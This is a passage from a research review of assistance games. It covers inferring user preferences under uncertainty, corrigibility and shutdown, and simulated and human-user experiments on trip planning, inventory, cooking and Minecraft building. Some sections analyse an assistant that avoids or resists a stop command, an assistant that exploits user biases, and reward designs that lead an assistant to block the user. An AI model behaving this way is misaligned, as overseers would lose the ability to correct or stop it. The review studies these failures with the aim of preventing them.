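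One reply is that an assistant can safely defer less as it becomes more certain, if its model is right. Suppose the prior gives the user's real preferences some probability, and the user model describes their errors correctly. An assistant that is 97 per cent sure the user is a saver will then be right about 97 times in 100. It stops asking because the user's occasional mistakes would do more damage than its own. On this view, the objection is to wrong priors and wrong user models, which uncertainty about θ was never supposed to fix.

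This reply is correct but incomplete, because people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the model is wrong. Nobody knows how to specify a prior and a user model that would reliably lead to the right values after enough observation. The stakes also differ between tasks. An overconfident trip planner can waste an afternoon, while a much more capable system that resisted correction could do lasting harm.

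Deference also requires the user to be able to object. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the assistant incorrigible in the short term when the inference ceiling leaves the user with no move that prevents the wrong outcome. They argue that treating the user's moves as signals makes the assistant corrigible again, but asking the user would also work.

### When the model is confidently wrong

After the art lover who won't consider distant galleries chooses two gardens and two markets, the softmax assistant gives "art lover" a probability of 0.003. The assistant could now buy a pass to a gallery on the user's route, worth 3 to an art lover and −1 to anyone else. It calculates an expected gain of 0.01 from asking about the pass, so it won't ask if the penalty for interrupting is 0.1. But the user would say yes and gain 3. The assistant's wrong model led to both its wrong belief about the user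 and its decision not to check that belief.

Milli and colleagues tested a related error in simulations with 10 actions per step. When the assistant's model left out some of the features that the user cared about, the assistant disobeyed too often, and the user could be worse off than with an assistant that always obeyed. When the model included extra, irrelevant features, the assistant obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. They therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model. For the trip, that means including parameters for river views and walking distance even if most users may not care about them. However, inference takes longer with more parameters, so this advice conflicts with the need to update quickly.

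They also found that a simpler estimate can be safer than using the posterior optimally. Suppose an assistant ignores the prior and picks the θ that makes the observed orders most likely. A wrong β only rescales this estimate, so the assistant chooses the same actions whatever β it assumes. It also follows the user's first order whenever some θ would make that order the best one. An assistant that plans with the full posterior is not guaranteed to do either.

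The second property makes their trial period work. The assistant obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each order separately, whether the θ that best explains it would also make it the best action. It nearly always should. If the user keeps ordering stops by the river, and no combination of topic interests and price tolerance makes those stops optimal, the model is probably missing something, so the assistant continues to obey. In the simulations, this check helped when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

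In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), Carey (2017) objects that such a check can depend on the part of the model that is wrong. To adapt Carey's example to the trip, suppose the assistant's software records flexible and non-refundable tickets as the same action. The user always orders flexible tickets, and the assistant passes its own test by correctly predicting "buy a ticket" every time. Once the trial ends, it buys non-refundable tickets at every step.

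Carey's main example involves a programming error. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, and a safe one is worth 1. One assistant in ten has a sign error, so it values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. It always takes the risky action, whatever the user orders, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. In 5 per cent of cases, the assistant is faulty and θ is 1, so the user loses 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5. Since the user can never gain more than 2, they would be better off without the assistant.

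A stop command worth 0 doesn't help if the assistant decides whether to obey it, because a faulty assistant expects at least 2 from carrying on. If the programmers hard-wire the command, the user can order the safe action and stop the assistant if it disobeys. This earns 1 with a working assistant and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

But a faulty assistant will avoid situations in which the stop command works if it can. Carey considers two ways to prevent this by rewarding the assistant for stopping. If the reward is large, a working assistant also stops and does nothing useful. If the reward exactly equals what the assistant would have expected from carrying on, it is indifferent to being stopped, but it will still avoid the command if doing so brings even the slightest advantage. Carey prefers a small override module that is simple enough for programmers to verify and works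 even if the prior or the reward function is wrong. The rest of the system would also need an incentive to keep the module, and Carey leaves open how to design that incentive.

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown *lexical priority*, which means the assistant compares its options first by whether they comply with a shutdown instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. No amount of task reward can then outweigh the instruction, so the sign error in Carey's game wouldn't matter once the user had ordered a stop. This works only if the ranking is implemented correctly and the assistant recognises the instruction. Lexical priority also suits only rare commands, because an assistant that ranked asking above everything else would never finish planning the trip.

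The signalling-game paper also supports the original case for uncertainty. It proves that deferring to a user who makes random errors is never the best choice for an assistant with no uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons by the user, an assistant that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Assistants that kept some approximation of the posterior sometimes did, and the choice of approximation made little difference. Some representation of uncertainty is therefore necessary, but Carey's examples show that it isn't sufficient, because the faulty assistant in them was also uncertain about θ.

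Their later paper describes another way an assistant can become too confident. Users often have to choose between options they can't compare, such as a beautiful but expensive garden and a dull but free market. If the assistant insists on an answer, the user may pick the garden in the morning and the market in the afternoon. A model with a single scale of value would treat this as error. If the assistant responds by lowering its estimate of the user's reliability, it will also ask less about other things. If β for the answer is 0.25 instead of 1, the value of asking about the garden ticket after the first choice falls from 0.54 to −0.13, and the assistant buys the ticket without asking.

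The remedy is to let the user say that neither option is better, and to learn several scales of value instead of one. The assistant then needs a rule for handling that answer. Benavoli and colleagues consider a user who can't tell two options apart when their values are close, and treat the result of asking as a pair of possible payoffs. Under a strict rule, the assistant asks only if the lower expected payoff is at least as good as the best it could do alone. A lenient rule requires this only of the higher one, so the assistant defers more often.

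## Tests with simulated users

A researcher who simulates a user chooses that user's preferences, so they can calculate exactly how much an assistant's help was worth to the user. De Peuter and Kaski tested their assistant this way on the day-trip task and on an inventory management task.

### The day trip

In each of 75 runs, De Peuter and Kaski drew a new city and a new user at random. The user chose in the two stages described earlier, first thinking of an action and then deciding whether to switch to the recommended one. On average, six of the 20 topics interested the user, and each sight belonged to two topics. The value of a trip was the product of two scores:

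f(s; θ) = enjoyment × willingness to pay

Enjoyment is the total visiting time divided by the 12 hours available, with each visit weighted by the share of the sight's topics that interest the user. A 30-minute visit counts as 15 minutes if only one of the sight's two topics interests the user. Willingness to pay falls from 1 towards 0 as the total admission price passes the user's limit, which averages 140. For a user with a limit of 140, it is 0.84 at a total of 130 and 0.16 at 150. Admission averages about 10 per sight, so adding a 14th sight may lower the value of the whole trip for such a user.

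About half the users had the anchoring bias, which restricts them severely at first. The trip starts at the centre of the map, and only about nine of the 100 sights lie within 500 metres of that point.

De Peuter and Kaski tested an assistant that only gave advice and one that could also change the trip itself, which they call advice with automation. They compared both with four alternatives:

- The user plans the trip alone.
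- The assistant watches the user plan alone for a number of steps, infers θ and ψ, then clears the list and builds a trip itself.
- The assistant asks the user to compare pairs of complete trips, then builds one itself.
- Under *partial automation*, the assistant builds the trip but can hand any step to the user, who then acts without advice. This alternative represents earlier assistance games such as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues', with bias inference added.

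The tests measured the trip's value after a given number of interactions, counting each user action and each answered question as one. This favours automation early on, because an automated assistant can build a whole trip before the user has done anything, while one that only advises needs the user to make every change. Even so, from 18 interactions onward, users who received advice had significantly better trips than users of each of the four alternatives. With advice and automation together, this was true from 8 interactions onward.

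In a further 50 runs, no user had the anchoring bias, and the assistant was given this information. Advice alone beat the alternatives after 9 interactions, and automation added no significant benefit. In the main experiment, automation probably helped mostly by adding distant sights that anchored users refused to consider. This counts as an improvement because f penalizes long walks only for the time they take. A real person who keeps turning down distant sights may dislike walking, and an assistant that added them anyway would then be overriding that preference.

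After two interactions, the assistant identified with 95 per cent accuracy which users were anchored. The map partly explains this speed, because an unbiased user picking sights at random would choose one more than 500 metres away about nine times in ten, and a single such choice rules out the bias. It also helped that the assistant had only two possibilities to distinguish, anchored or not. It could not distinguish the biased and unbiased users that Biechy and colleagues constructed, however long it observed them, because they act identically.

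Users accepted more of the advice over the first five interactions, as the error in the inferred preferences fell. After ten interactions they accepted much less, although the error had levelled off. They would also have accepted fewer random recommendations at that stage, so the likely cause is that few worthwhile sights were left. A low acceptance rate late in a task therefore doesn't mean that the assistant has misunderstood the user.

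A run with advice alone used about ten hours of processor time on average, or roughly 20 minutes for each of its 30 interactions.

### Managing an inventory

In the inventory task, the user cannot undo a bad choice as they can in the trip by removing a sight. The user runs a business like a bakery with three products, and decides at each of 50 steps how much of each to make. Quantities are multiples of two and total at most 12 units, which gives 84 possible production plans per step. Sales bring in profit, unsold stock costs money to store, and customers who find the shelves empty may not return. θ contains the profit on each product and the penalties for storage and lost customers.

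The assistant knows the probability distribution of demand, but the user plans with a single estimate:

estimated demand = mean + ψ × standard deviation

An optimist has a positive ψ and tends to make too much, while a pessimist has a negative ψ and tends to make too little. If demand averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.75, a user with ψ = 1 plans for a demand of 2.75.

De Peuter and Kaski ran this experiment 20 times. The table gives the average total reward, with later rewards slightly discounted. It includes three versions of the advising assistant that assumed a value of ψ instead of inferring it.

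| Method | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Automation that knows the user's θ | 187.6 |
| Advice | 185.5 |
| Advice, assuming every user is an optimist (ψ = 1) | 179.9 |
| Advice, assuming no bias (ψ = 0) | 175.5 |
| Advice with automation | 175.0 |
| Advice, assuming every user is a pessimist (ψ = −1) | 173.3 |
| Watching for 10 steps, then automation | 165.6 |
| Partial automation | 163.1 |
| User alone | 123.7 |

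Advice closed 97 per cent of the gap between a user working alone and automation that knew the user's preferences. It performed significantly better than each of its three variants. The standard errors are large, between about 8 and 12, but every method was tested on the same 20 users, so a paired test can detect smaller differences than these errors suggest.

Most of the improvement in the inventory task came from having a reasonably well-informed adviser, and inferring the user's bias added only a small part. The three assistants that assumed a bias instead of inferring it still achieved between 80 and 91 per cent of the full method's improvement over working alone, even though about half of all users had a ψ beyond ±1. In the day trip, the assistant that inferred anchoring gained its advantage only after 11 interactions.

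Advice with automation did worse than advice alone by 10.5. This is surprising because an ideal planner can ignore extra options, so having them can't make it do worse on average. The shortfall probably comes from approximations. The planner looked only four steps ahead in a 50-step task, and it planned with 200 particles drawn from a filter of 2,048.

The short lookahead may also explain why partial automation did badly. In this task it never handed control to the user, so it learned nothing about them and worked from its prior throughout. Letting an error-prone user decide alone lowers the reward immediately, while the benefit of learning θ is spread over dozens of later steps beyond the planner's lookahead. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well an assistant of this type would do if it planned further ahead.

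The best method also depends on how many decisions the user is willing to make. If the user makes very few, automation from the prior does best. From 19 decisions onward, advice with automation does best, until advice alone overtakes it at 50. Advice alone requires the user to make all 50 decisions.

### Why advice did well, and when it would not

In the day trip task, the assistant that gave advice inferred the user's preferences slightly more accurately than the automated assistants did. De Peuter and Kaski consider the difference too small to explain its better trips. They suggest that advice did well mainly because users ignore bad suggestions, whereas a bad direct change ends up in the trip.

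Another of De Peuter and Kaski's comparisons supports this explanation. They gave the assistant that watches and then automates 30 observations of the user in advance, then compared trips after equal numbers of changes, not counting those observations. Automation was ahead at first, but advice overtook it after about ten changes, even though the advising assistant started with no observations. The user seems to have contributed something that the better-informed assistant lacked. But they never varied how well users could recognise bad advice, so they did not test the explanation directly.

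The simulated users are very good at judging recommendations, because the rationality parameter for this step, β₂, is ten times the one for thinking of an action, β₁. Suppose a user thinking of an action favours their own idea over the recommended one by 1.5 to 1. When the user judges the recommendation, the odds against switching to it are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. If β₂ were equal to β₁, the odds would be 1.5 to 1, and the user would accept this bad suggestion 40 per cent of the time.

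Such a large gap is plausible for museums, but less so for the large code changes that Zhu and colleagues have in mind, which may take longer to check than to write. Zhu and colleagues assume that users reject what they can't easily check, which protects users but means that good proposals get rejected too. Being able to refuse would not protect a user who accepted such changes without checking them.

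Users can also fail to spot bad advice because they judge it by the same mistaken beliefs that distort their own choices. An optimistic baker who expects to sell 2.75 loaves when the true average is 2 will see nothing wrong with a suggestion to bake too many. De Peuter and Kaski reply that the assistant can allow for such biases if its user model includes them. Biases missing from the model are the most worrying, because they can cause the assistant both to give bad advice and to overestimate the chance that the user will refuse it. De Peuter and Kaski add that an assistant with a very accurate user model might exploit a person's biases to weaken their control.

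How the assistant presents its advice also matters. In *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2022), people playing planning games avoided more of a system's bad suggestions when it explained which intermediate goal each suggestion served than when it showed only the recommended action. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant gives no explanations.

### Users who follow only some of the advice

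Good advice can harm a user who follows only part of it. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows this with a two-step example, adapted here to the day trip. The user can visit a nearby gallery worth 0.5 or take a ferry to an island. The island has a sculpture park worth 1 and a tourist trap worth −1, and there is time for only one of them. Without advice, the user goes to the gallery. On the island, they would choose between the two sights at random.

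The best plan is the ferry followed by the sculpture park, so an assistant that considers only the task recommends both. Suppose the user accepts each recommendation with probability α and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The expected value is then

(1 − α) · 0.5 + α · [α · 1 + (1 − α) · 0] = (1 − α)/2 + α²

A user who accepts every recommendation gets a value of 1. At α = 0.8 the value is 0.74, but at α = 0.25 it is only 0.44, less than the 0.5 the user would have got alone. Whenever α is between 0 and 0.5, the recommendations leave the user worse off, although each would be right for someone who followed them all. The harm comes from accepting the first recommendation and refusing the second.

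The remedy is to plan for what the user will actually do. Dieckow and Murena replace the task's transition function with

T_α(s′ | s, a′) = α · T(s′ | s, a′) + (1 − α) · Σ_a π(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a)

where a′ is the recommended action and π is the user's own rule for choosing. The best policy for this modified task is the best advice for this user. At α = 0.25, it recommends the gallery.

They also state that a user who receives this advice does at least as well as they would alone, provided that the assistant knows both π and α. A simpler assistant could always recommend the action that would be best if the user carried on alone afterwards. If the user accepts, they do at least as well as they would have without advice, and if they refuse, nothing changes. The best advice must be at least as good as this. The simpler assistant doesn't need to know α, but its advice can be too cautious. It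 recommends the gallery to everyone, including users who would have followed its advice all the way to the sculpture park.

A new user's π and α are unknown, so Dieckow and Murena estimate them together. Writing ψ for the parameters of the user's own rule, the likelihood of action a after recommendation a′ is

P(a | s, a′, ψ, α) = α · 1[a = a′] + (1 − α) · π(a | s; ψ)

where 1[a = a′] is one if the user did what the assistant recommended and zero otherwise. For example, suppose a user would take the ferry unprompted with probability 0.1. If they take it after a recommendation, this favours α = 0.8 over α = 0.2 by 0.82 to 0.28, or about 3 to 1. If they don't, it favours α = 0.2 by 4 to 1.

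In De Peuter and Kaski's model, users are more likely to accept advice the better it looks to them. In the simplest version of Dieckow and Murena's model, α is the same for good and bad advice, so users are no more likely to refuse bad advice than good advice. The assistant's aim is also different, because it already knows which outcome is best and infers only how the user behaves. In the experiments, simulated users crossed a grid to reach a target worth 1, losing 0.01 per step, and some landmarks attracted or repelled them. The score ignored the landmarks, whose effects on users were considered biases. The experiments therefore test whether an assistant can adapt to a user's habits, not whether it can discover what the user wants.

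There were five experiments:

1. With 20 different sets of attractions, all known to the assistant, advice adapted to the user earned more on average than advice that was best for the task alone, and its results varied less. The advantage was largest when α was low.
2. When the assistant had the wrong value of α, it did worst if it greatly overestimated the user's willingness to accept advice.
3. When it had to infer both the user's habits and α, in a grid designed with strongly repellent areas, it did significantly better than task-optimal advice for α up to 0.3. It matched an assistant that knew the user.
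4. With a user who moved at random, it did about as well as task-optimal advice.
5. When users became less willing to accept advice over time and the assistant could stay silent, it saved its suggestions for the most important moments.

The second result probably depends on the task. In the ferry example, an assistant that takes α to be 0.8 when it is 0.25 loses the user 0.06. Underestimating α by the same amount loses 0.24, because the assistant recommends the gallery to someone who would have accepted the better plan. If the tourist trap were worth −3 instead of −1, overestimating α would lose 0.25 and underestimating it only 0.08. But even in the original example, only the overestimate leaves the user worse off than with no assistant.

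The assistant chooses its advice by drawing several possible users from its posterior, finding the best policy for each, and picking a recommendation at random in proportion to how many of those policies favour it. This method ignores how much each possible user stands to gain or lose. If six sampled users in ten would benefit slightly from the ferry and the other four would be much worse off, the assistant still recommends the ferry 60 per cent of the time.

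### Combining choices with instructions

People also give an assistant instructions, which are often ambiguous. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested whether their assistant, CLIPS, could interpret a person's instructions and actions together, using each to clarify the other.

CLIPS models an instruction as a partial summary of a plan. It assumes the person picks up to three important actions from the joint plan (four in the household task) and puts them into words. A language model estimates how likely the actual words are given each possible summary. CLIPS then adds up these probabilities over all the summaries a given plan could produce.

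Two weak sources of evidence can be useful together, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are four possible goals with equal priors. The person's movements alone give the goals probabilities of 0.40, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.10, and the instruction alone gives 0.45, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.05. If the two sources are independent given the goal, multiplying the probabilities and rescaling gives the first goal a probability of 0.72, because the instruction makes the second goal unlikely and the movements make the third unlikely.

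The researchers wrote 30 problems in which a person wants one of four gems behind locked doors, and 25 set in a simulated household with 6 to 12 possible goals, such as setting a table for three. The table shows the average probability that each version of the assistant gave to the true goal, and the length of the resulting plans relative to the full version's.

| Evidence used | Gems: true goal | Gems: plan length | Household: true goal | Household: plan length |
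|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and instructions | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |

With four gems, guessing would give 0.25, so actions alone hardly helped. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deliberately varied how much the actions and the instruction revealed, and in some problems the person spoke before acting. But in longer tasks without instructions, the partial-plan method discussed earlier often identified the goal from actions alone.

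In the gem problems, 97 per cent of the help that CLIPS chose was correct, although it gave the true goal a probability of only 0.74. The same help often serves several goals. In one problem, the person asks the assistant to unlock a red door, and there are two. One leads to both gems that the person might want, so the assistant opens it without needing to know which gem the person wants. However, CLIPS plans with the QMDP shortcut, so it never acts or asks questions to learn more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest adding clarifying questions.

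One hundred people also judged the gem problems, 15 each. On average, they gave the true goal a probability of 0.67, and their average judgements correlated with those of CLIPS at 0.93. CLIPS therefore interprets these scenes much as human onlookers do. The people in the scenes were invented, so the correlation doesn't show that real users act or speak as the model assumes.

### When the user and the assistant share a model

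De Peuter and Kaski drew their simulated users from the same prior that the assistant started with. The users followed the same two-stage rule that the assistant used for inference, and calculated action values with the same limited search. If the assistant had also computed its posterior exactly, Bayes' theorem would have guaranteed that its probabilities were right on average. For example, 95 per cent of the users it considered 95 per cent likely to be anchored would have been anchored.

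Tests with simulated users can therefore reveal errors in the approximations and the planning. Here they revealed that the particle filter became confident in the wrong preferences and that automation lowered rewards. They can also show which form of help is best for users who behave as the model predicts. They can't show whether real people choose differently, because the simulated users all follow the model.

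The simulated users differed slightly from the assistant's model of them. The assistant always assumed β₁ = 2, while the users' true values ranged from 1 to 4, but De Peuter and Kaski report that this did not affect the quality of its help. The inventory assistants that assumed the wrong ψ still gave useful advice. In each case, though, the assistant had the right kind of user model with only a wrong number in it. De Peuter and Kaski say that they did not test errors in the user model itself, and that a perfect model of a person is unlikely.

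Simulations by Chan and colleagues suggest that this omission is serious, because wrongly assuming the softmax rule harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. Hong and colleagues give a more optimistic bound, but it depends on the distance between the assumed user model and the real user. That distance is zero by construction when the simulated user and the assistant share a model.

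Dieckow and Murena's random user is a step towards a harder test because it has no habits to infer. With this user, the assistant lost its advantage over task-optimal advice but did no worse than it. A user with consistent habits that the model can't represent might be more of a problem, because the assistant could become confident in the wrong explanation.

The CLIPS problems avoid some of this circularity because the researchers wrote the actions and instructions by hand instead of generating them from the user model. But the same researchers built the model and adjusted it to the problems. For the household tasks, they chose a prior for β to match the less efficient actions in that set, and they left instructions that mention the speaker's own actions out of the model because the set contained none. The simulated person who carried out the rest of each task also followed the joint plan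 assumed in CLIPS, and gave up on the assistant only when its actions looked ten times more likely to be random than helpful.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) covers users simulated by language models and separates two problems that also apply here. Simulated users may behave differently from people, and the automatic score may differ from how people would rate the help they received. A better user model would address only the first problem. In the day trip, the score is the value of the finished list of sights, so an assistant that interrupts with 30 recommendations scores no lower if the user finds them tiresome or decides never to use it again.

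## Tests with human participants

Tests with people can reveal errors in the user model that don't show up in simulations, because real people don't choose by a formula that the researcher wrote. But their preferences are hidden from the researcher as well as from the assistant, so most studies assign each participant a goal, such as a particular house to build. The researcher then knows θ, and the assistant has to infer it from the participant's choices.

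### Doors, recipes and folders

Fern and colleagues tested their hidden-goal model with 12 computer science graduate students, each in a single session. In the first game, the student crosses a grid of 49 squares to fetch wood, food or gold. Every square has four doors, and an open door closes after one step. After each of the student's actions, the assistant can open a door. Only the doors the student opens count as effort. If the assistant opens the wrong door, the student opens the right one, as they would have without help. Since a wrong guess did no harm, the assistant always opened a door.

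In the second game, the student cooks one of eight dishes with ingredients from two shelves. The assistant can take several actions in a row, such as opening a shelf, fetching an ingredient and mixing. Here the student can't ignore a mistake. Fern and colleagues did not let the assistant pour ingredients into the bowl, because nobody can undo that.

In both games, the assistant used the QMDP shortcut, so it valued each action as if the goal would be revealed one step later. It estimated those values either by calculating them in advance for a default softmax user or by simulating the rest of the task, assuming that the user would carry on alone after the assistant's next action.

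| Game | How the assistant estimated values | Fewest actions alone | Actions with assistant | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | calculated in advance | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Doors | simulated | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Cooking | calculated in advance | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |
| Cooking | simulated | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |

No participants played without the assistant. The "alone" figures are the calculated minimum for a player who makes no mistakes, so the saving over real unassisted players would probably be larger. In the door game, an assistant that opened doors at random would have saved 25 per cent, and one given the goal would have saved 78 per cent. The better version's saving was a little over halfway between these two figures.

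In the cooking game, the simulating assistant acted sooner, while the other assistant tended to wait until one dish was much more probable than the rest. It probably waited because its plans assumed that it would know the goal at the next step and could help from then on, and so treated waiting as nearly harmless.

The simulating assistant in the door game also learned the players' habits. It began with the softmax rule and treated it as if it were a number α₀ of earlier observations. After n real choices in state s by players with goal θ, of which n(a) were action a, its estimate was

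P(a | s, θ) = [α₀ · p_softmax(a | s, θ) + n(a)] / (α₀ + n)

For example, if two doors are equally good, α₀ is 10, and players have chosen the left door nine of ten times, the estimate for the left door rises from 0.5 to 0.7. This learning is useful because some students kept to a fixed path whatever the assistant did, while others changed their route when a door opened.

The third test used real goals but simulated the user's reactions. Fern and colleagues took the target folders from a log of 810 requests to open or save a file, and a simulated user accepted any suggested folder that shortened the way to the target. The average was 1.37 clicks per request with an existing program and 1.23 with the new assistant, which considered every folder instead of only those used before and revised its suggestions after each click. The existing program had already reduced the average from 2.6 clicks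 with the standard Windows dialogue, so the further gain was modest.

### A building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Unlike the door and cooking games, Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a task with too many possible goals to list, so they used a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The grid has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and each holds one of ten block types, including air. Here θ is a target house, taken from a collection of houses that people had designed freely. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible targets, so exact enumeration and a fixed sample of candidate houses would both be impractical.

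Let d(s, θ) be the smallest number of blocks that anyone would have to place or break to turn the current grid into the target house. The reward for a step is the reduction in that number:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

The reward is 1 for a correct action and −1 for an incorrect one. If the assistant assigns probability p to a block being correct, the expected immediate reward for placing it is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. To maximize immediate reward alone, the assistant should place a block only when p is above one half.

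Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely when higher rewards follow them. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. At the start of training it cannot yet predict what the house looks like, so nearly every block it places is wrong and loses a point, which it can avoid by doing nothing. To do better, it would have to learn to predict the house, with only the reward to learn from. But the reward also includes the user's good and bad moves over episodes of up to 1,500 steps, and this noise obscures the effect of any one block.

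Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and adding a separate training signal for correct blocks helped slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the first change could be dangerous, because an assistant rewarded only for its own blocks may gain by preventing the user from placing any.

### Separating prediction from action

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, is based on AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining tree search with a neural network. The new network reads the whole history of the game and produces four outputs:

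- the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house
- the probability of each possible next action by the user
- a first suggestion of what the assistant should do
- an estimate of the total reward still to come.

In training, the first two outputs have a correct answer at every step, because the simulation records the target house and the user's next action. The network can therefore learn to predict the house without relying on the noisy reward. For the training houses and the assumed user model, this pushes its prediction towards the posterior. The network gives separate probabilities for each position, so it can't represent the requirement that two walls have the same height, but those probabilities are enough to calculate the expected reward of a single block.

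The assistant chooses its actions with a tree search like De Peuter and Kaski's, except that the network makes a new prediction after every simulated step instead of the search drawing a θ for each simulation. The search draws the user's action from the predicted probabilities and averages the reward over the predicted houses. It scores the assistant's block with the prediction made before the user replies and the user's block with the one made after, because only the user's action is evidence about the house. The network's other two outputs guide which actions the search tries and estimate the value of the steps beyond where it stops.

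The table shows averages over 1,000 games with houses the assistants had not seen in training. The simulated user imitated real players.

| Assistant | House completed | User's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the user took 21 per cent fewer actions, and the pair completed more of the house. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the network had already learned what the search could add. In a smaller test, removing the network's memory of earlier steps eliminated the assistant's contribution, because it could no longer use the user's past actions as evidence.

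### How well user models predict people

An assistant trained with a simulated user may fail with a real one, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight user models with recordings of people. Five people built houses in 18 sessions, working alone in half of the sessions and with an experienced player's help in the other half. Each model's score is its cross-entropy, the average of −log P(a | s, θ) over the actions people took, so lower is better. The table gives each model's score for people playing alone, and how much of a house the model completed by itself in a given time.

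| User model | Cross-entropy | After 5 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-rational, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Near-rational, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The near-rational model approximates the softmax rule. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, its score of 12.23 means that it typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 1 in 200,000, compared with about 15 per cent for the imitation model. The game has about 20,000 actions, so guessing uniformly among them would have scored 9.9, which is better than the near-rational model. That model was badly overconfident as well as inaccurate. An assistant that used it as the likelihood could rule out the right house because of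 one ordinary human choice. This supports Ghosal and colleagues' advice to guess a low β.

The result doesn't show that every softmax model would do so badly. A house can be built in an enormous number of equally good orders, and an exact softmax rule would divide the probability evenly among them. A trained network may instead favor one order and give the others low probability. The door game probably suited the softmax rule better, since a player has nine actions and can easily see a short route.

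The recordings are also evidence against the assumption that people follow a fixed rule based only on the current state. Removing memory from the imitation model worsened its score from 1.89 to 2.13. This may be because a player's next action depends on what they were just doing, or because memory lets the model infer the player's skill.

The imitation model predicted single actions best but built much more slowly than people did. Its small errors accumulate, since each wrong block leads to a situation that the recordings don't cover. *Imitation with planning* starts from the imitation model's probabilities and uses tree search to shift them towards actions that improve the house. This resembles the derivation of the softmax rule from default tendencies and mental effort, with the imitation model supplying the defaults. Imitation with planning predicted actions slightly less well, but it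 built at about the speed of a person. The match in speed is partly by design, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose how strongly the search shifts the probabilities. A weaker shift predicted actions better, with a score of 1.91, but completed only 36 per cent of a house in five minutes.

They then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. Imitation with planning produced the best assistants, and the two near-rational models produced the worst. This is probably because an assistant has to learn from whole games as well as single actions. If its partner is slow and error-prone, it practises on half-built houses that a real player would have finished or corrected, while a near-perfect partner gives it little practice at interpreting mistakes. Adding planning makes the imitated player competent without making it behave much less like a human.

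This comparison somewhat favours imitation with planning, because six of the eight test partners were built on imitation. It also involved no people. The human study included only the assistant trained with the combined recordings and imitation with planning, so nobody knows how much worse the others would have done with people.

### Sixteen people build a house

Laidlaw and colleagues recruited 16 participants and gave each a different house, displayed as translucent blocks that the assistant couldn't see. Everyone built their house once for practice and then four more times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with a human expert. The order varied between participants to balance out the effect of practice, and nobody knew which assistant they had.

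On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 ± 0.4 on average, the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 ± 0.3 and the human expert at 4.0 ± 0.5 (90 per cent confidence intervals). Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. They were especially impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one game, it built the walls too high, but when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

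The low score of the imitation-trained assistant is weaker evidence against imitation in general. After pretraining on 10,000 simulated games, it had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to learn from, while AssistanceZero could practise with a simulated user for as long as necessary. In simulation, the imitation-trained assistant built about 3 per cent of the house, compared with 26 per cent for AssistanceZero.

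The human expert couldn't see the target either, so the expert's rating gives some idea of how much an assistant can help by watching. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, also had people play the assistant, but in conversation with a simulated user who starts with a vague request. Someone who wants a toy excavator might ask only for something to keep a child busy. People identified the intended task 48 per cent of the time, while language models averaged between 22 and 32 per cent, depending on the type of task. A skilled assistant can therefore do better than current systems, though people still failed to identify the task more than half the time.

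### Inferring a goal from a joystick

Several studies from 2026 test similar inference with robot arms. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, deal with the problem of a goal missing from the assistant's list. A person steers the arm with a joystick, and a language model repeatedly proposes what they might be trying to do, such as opening the oven or cleaning a plate. Each proposal is a particle in a particle filter. The assistant stops collecting proposals when

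1 − (number of goals proposed only once) / (total number of proposals) ≥ 0.95

With 40 proposals, for example, it stops if at most two goals have come up only once. How often the model proposed a goal determines its prior probability. The likelihood then depends on how closely the person's steering matches the direction in which the assistant would move for that goal:

P(steering | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · [similarity + 1])

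The similarity is 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one. The assistant helps only when one goal has a probability above 0.8, and even then the person's steering makes up 90 per cent of the movement. No goal's probability can exceed 0.95. If the person is steering away from every proposed goal, the assistant stops helping, and the language model uses this information in its next proposals. These precautions limit the harm from a confident mistake, which a filter with a fixed list of goals can't detect.

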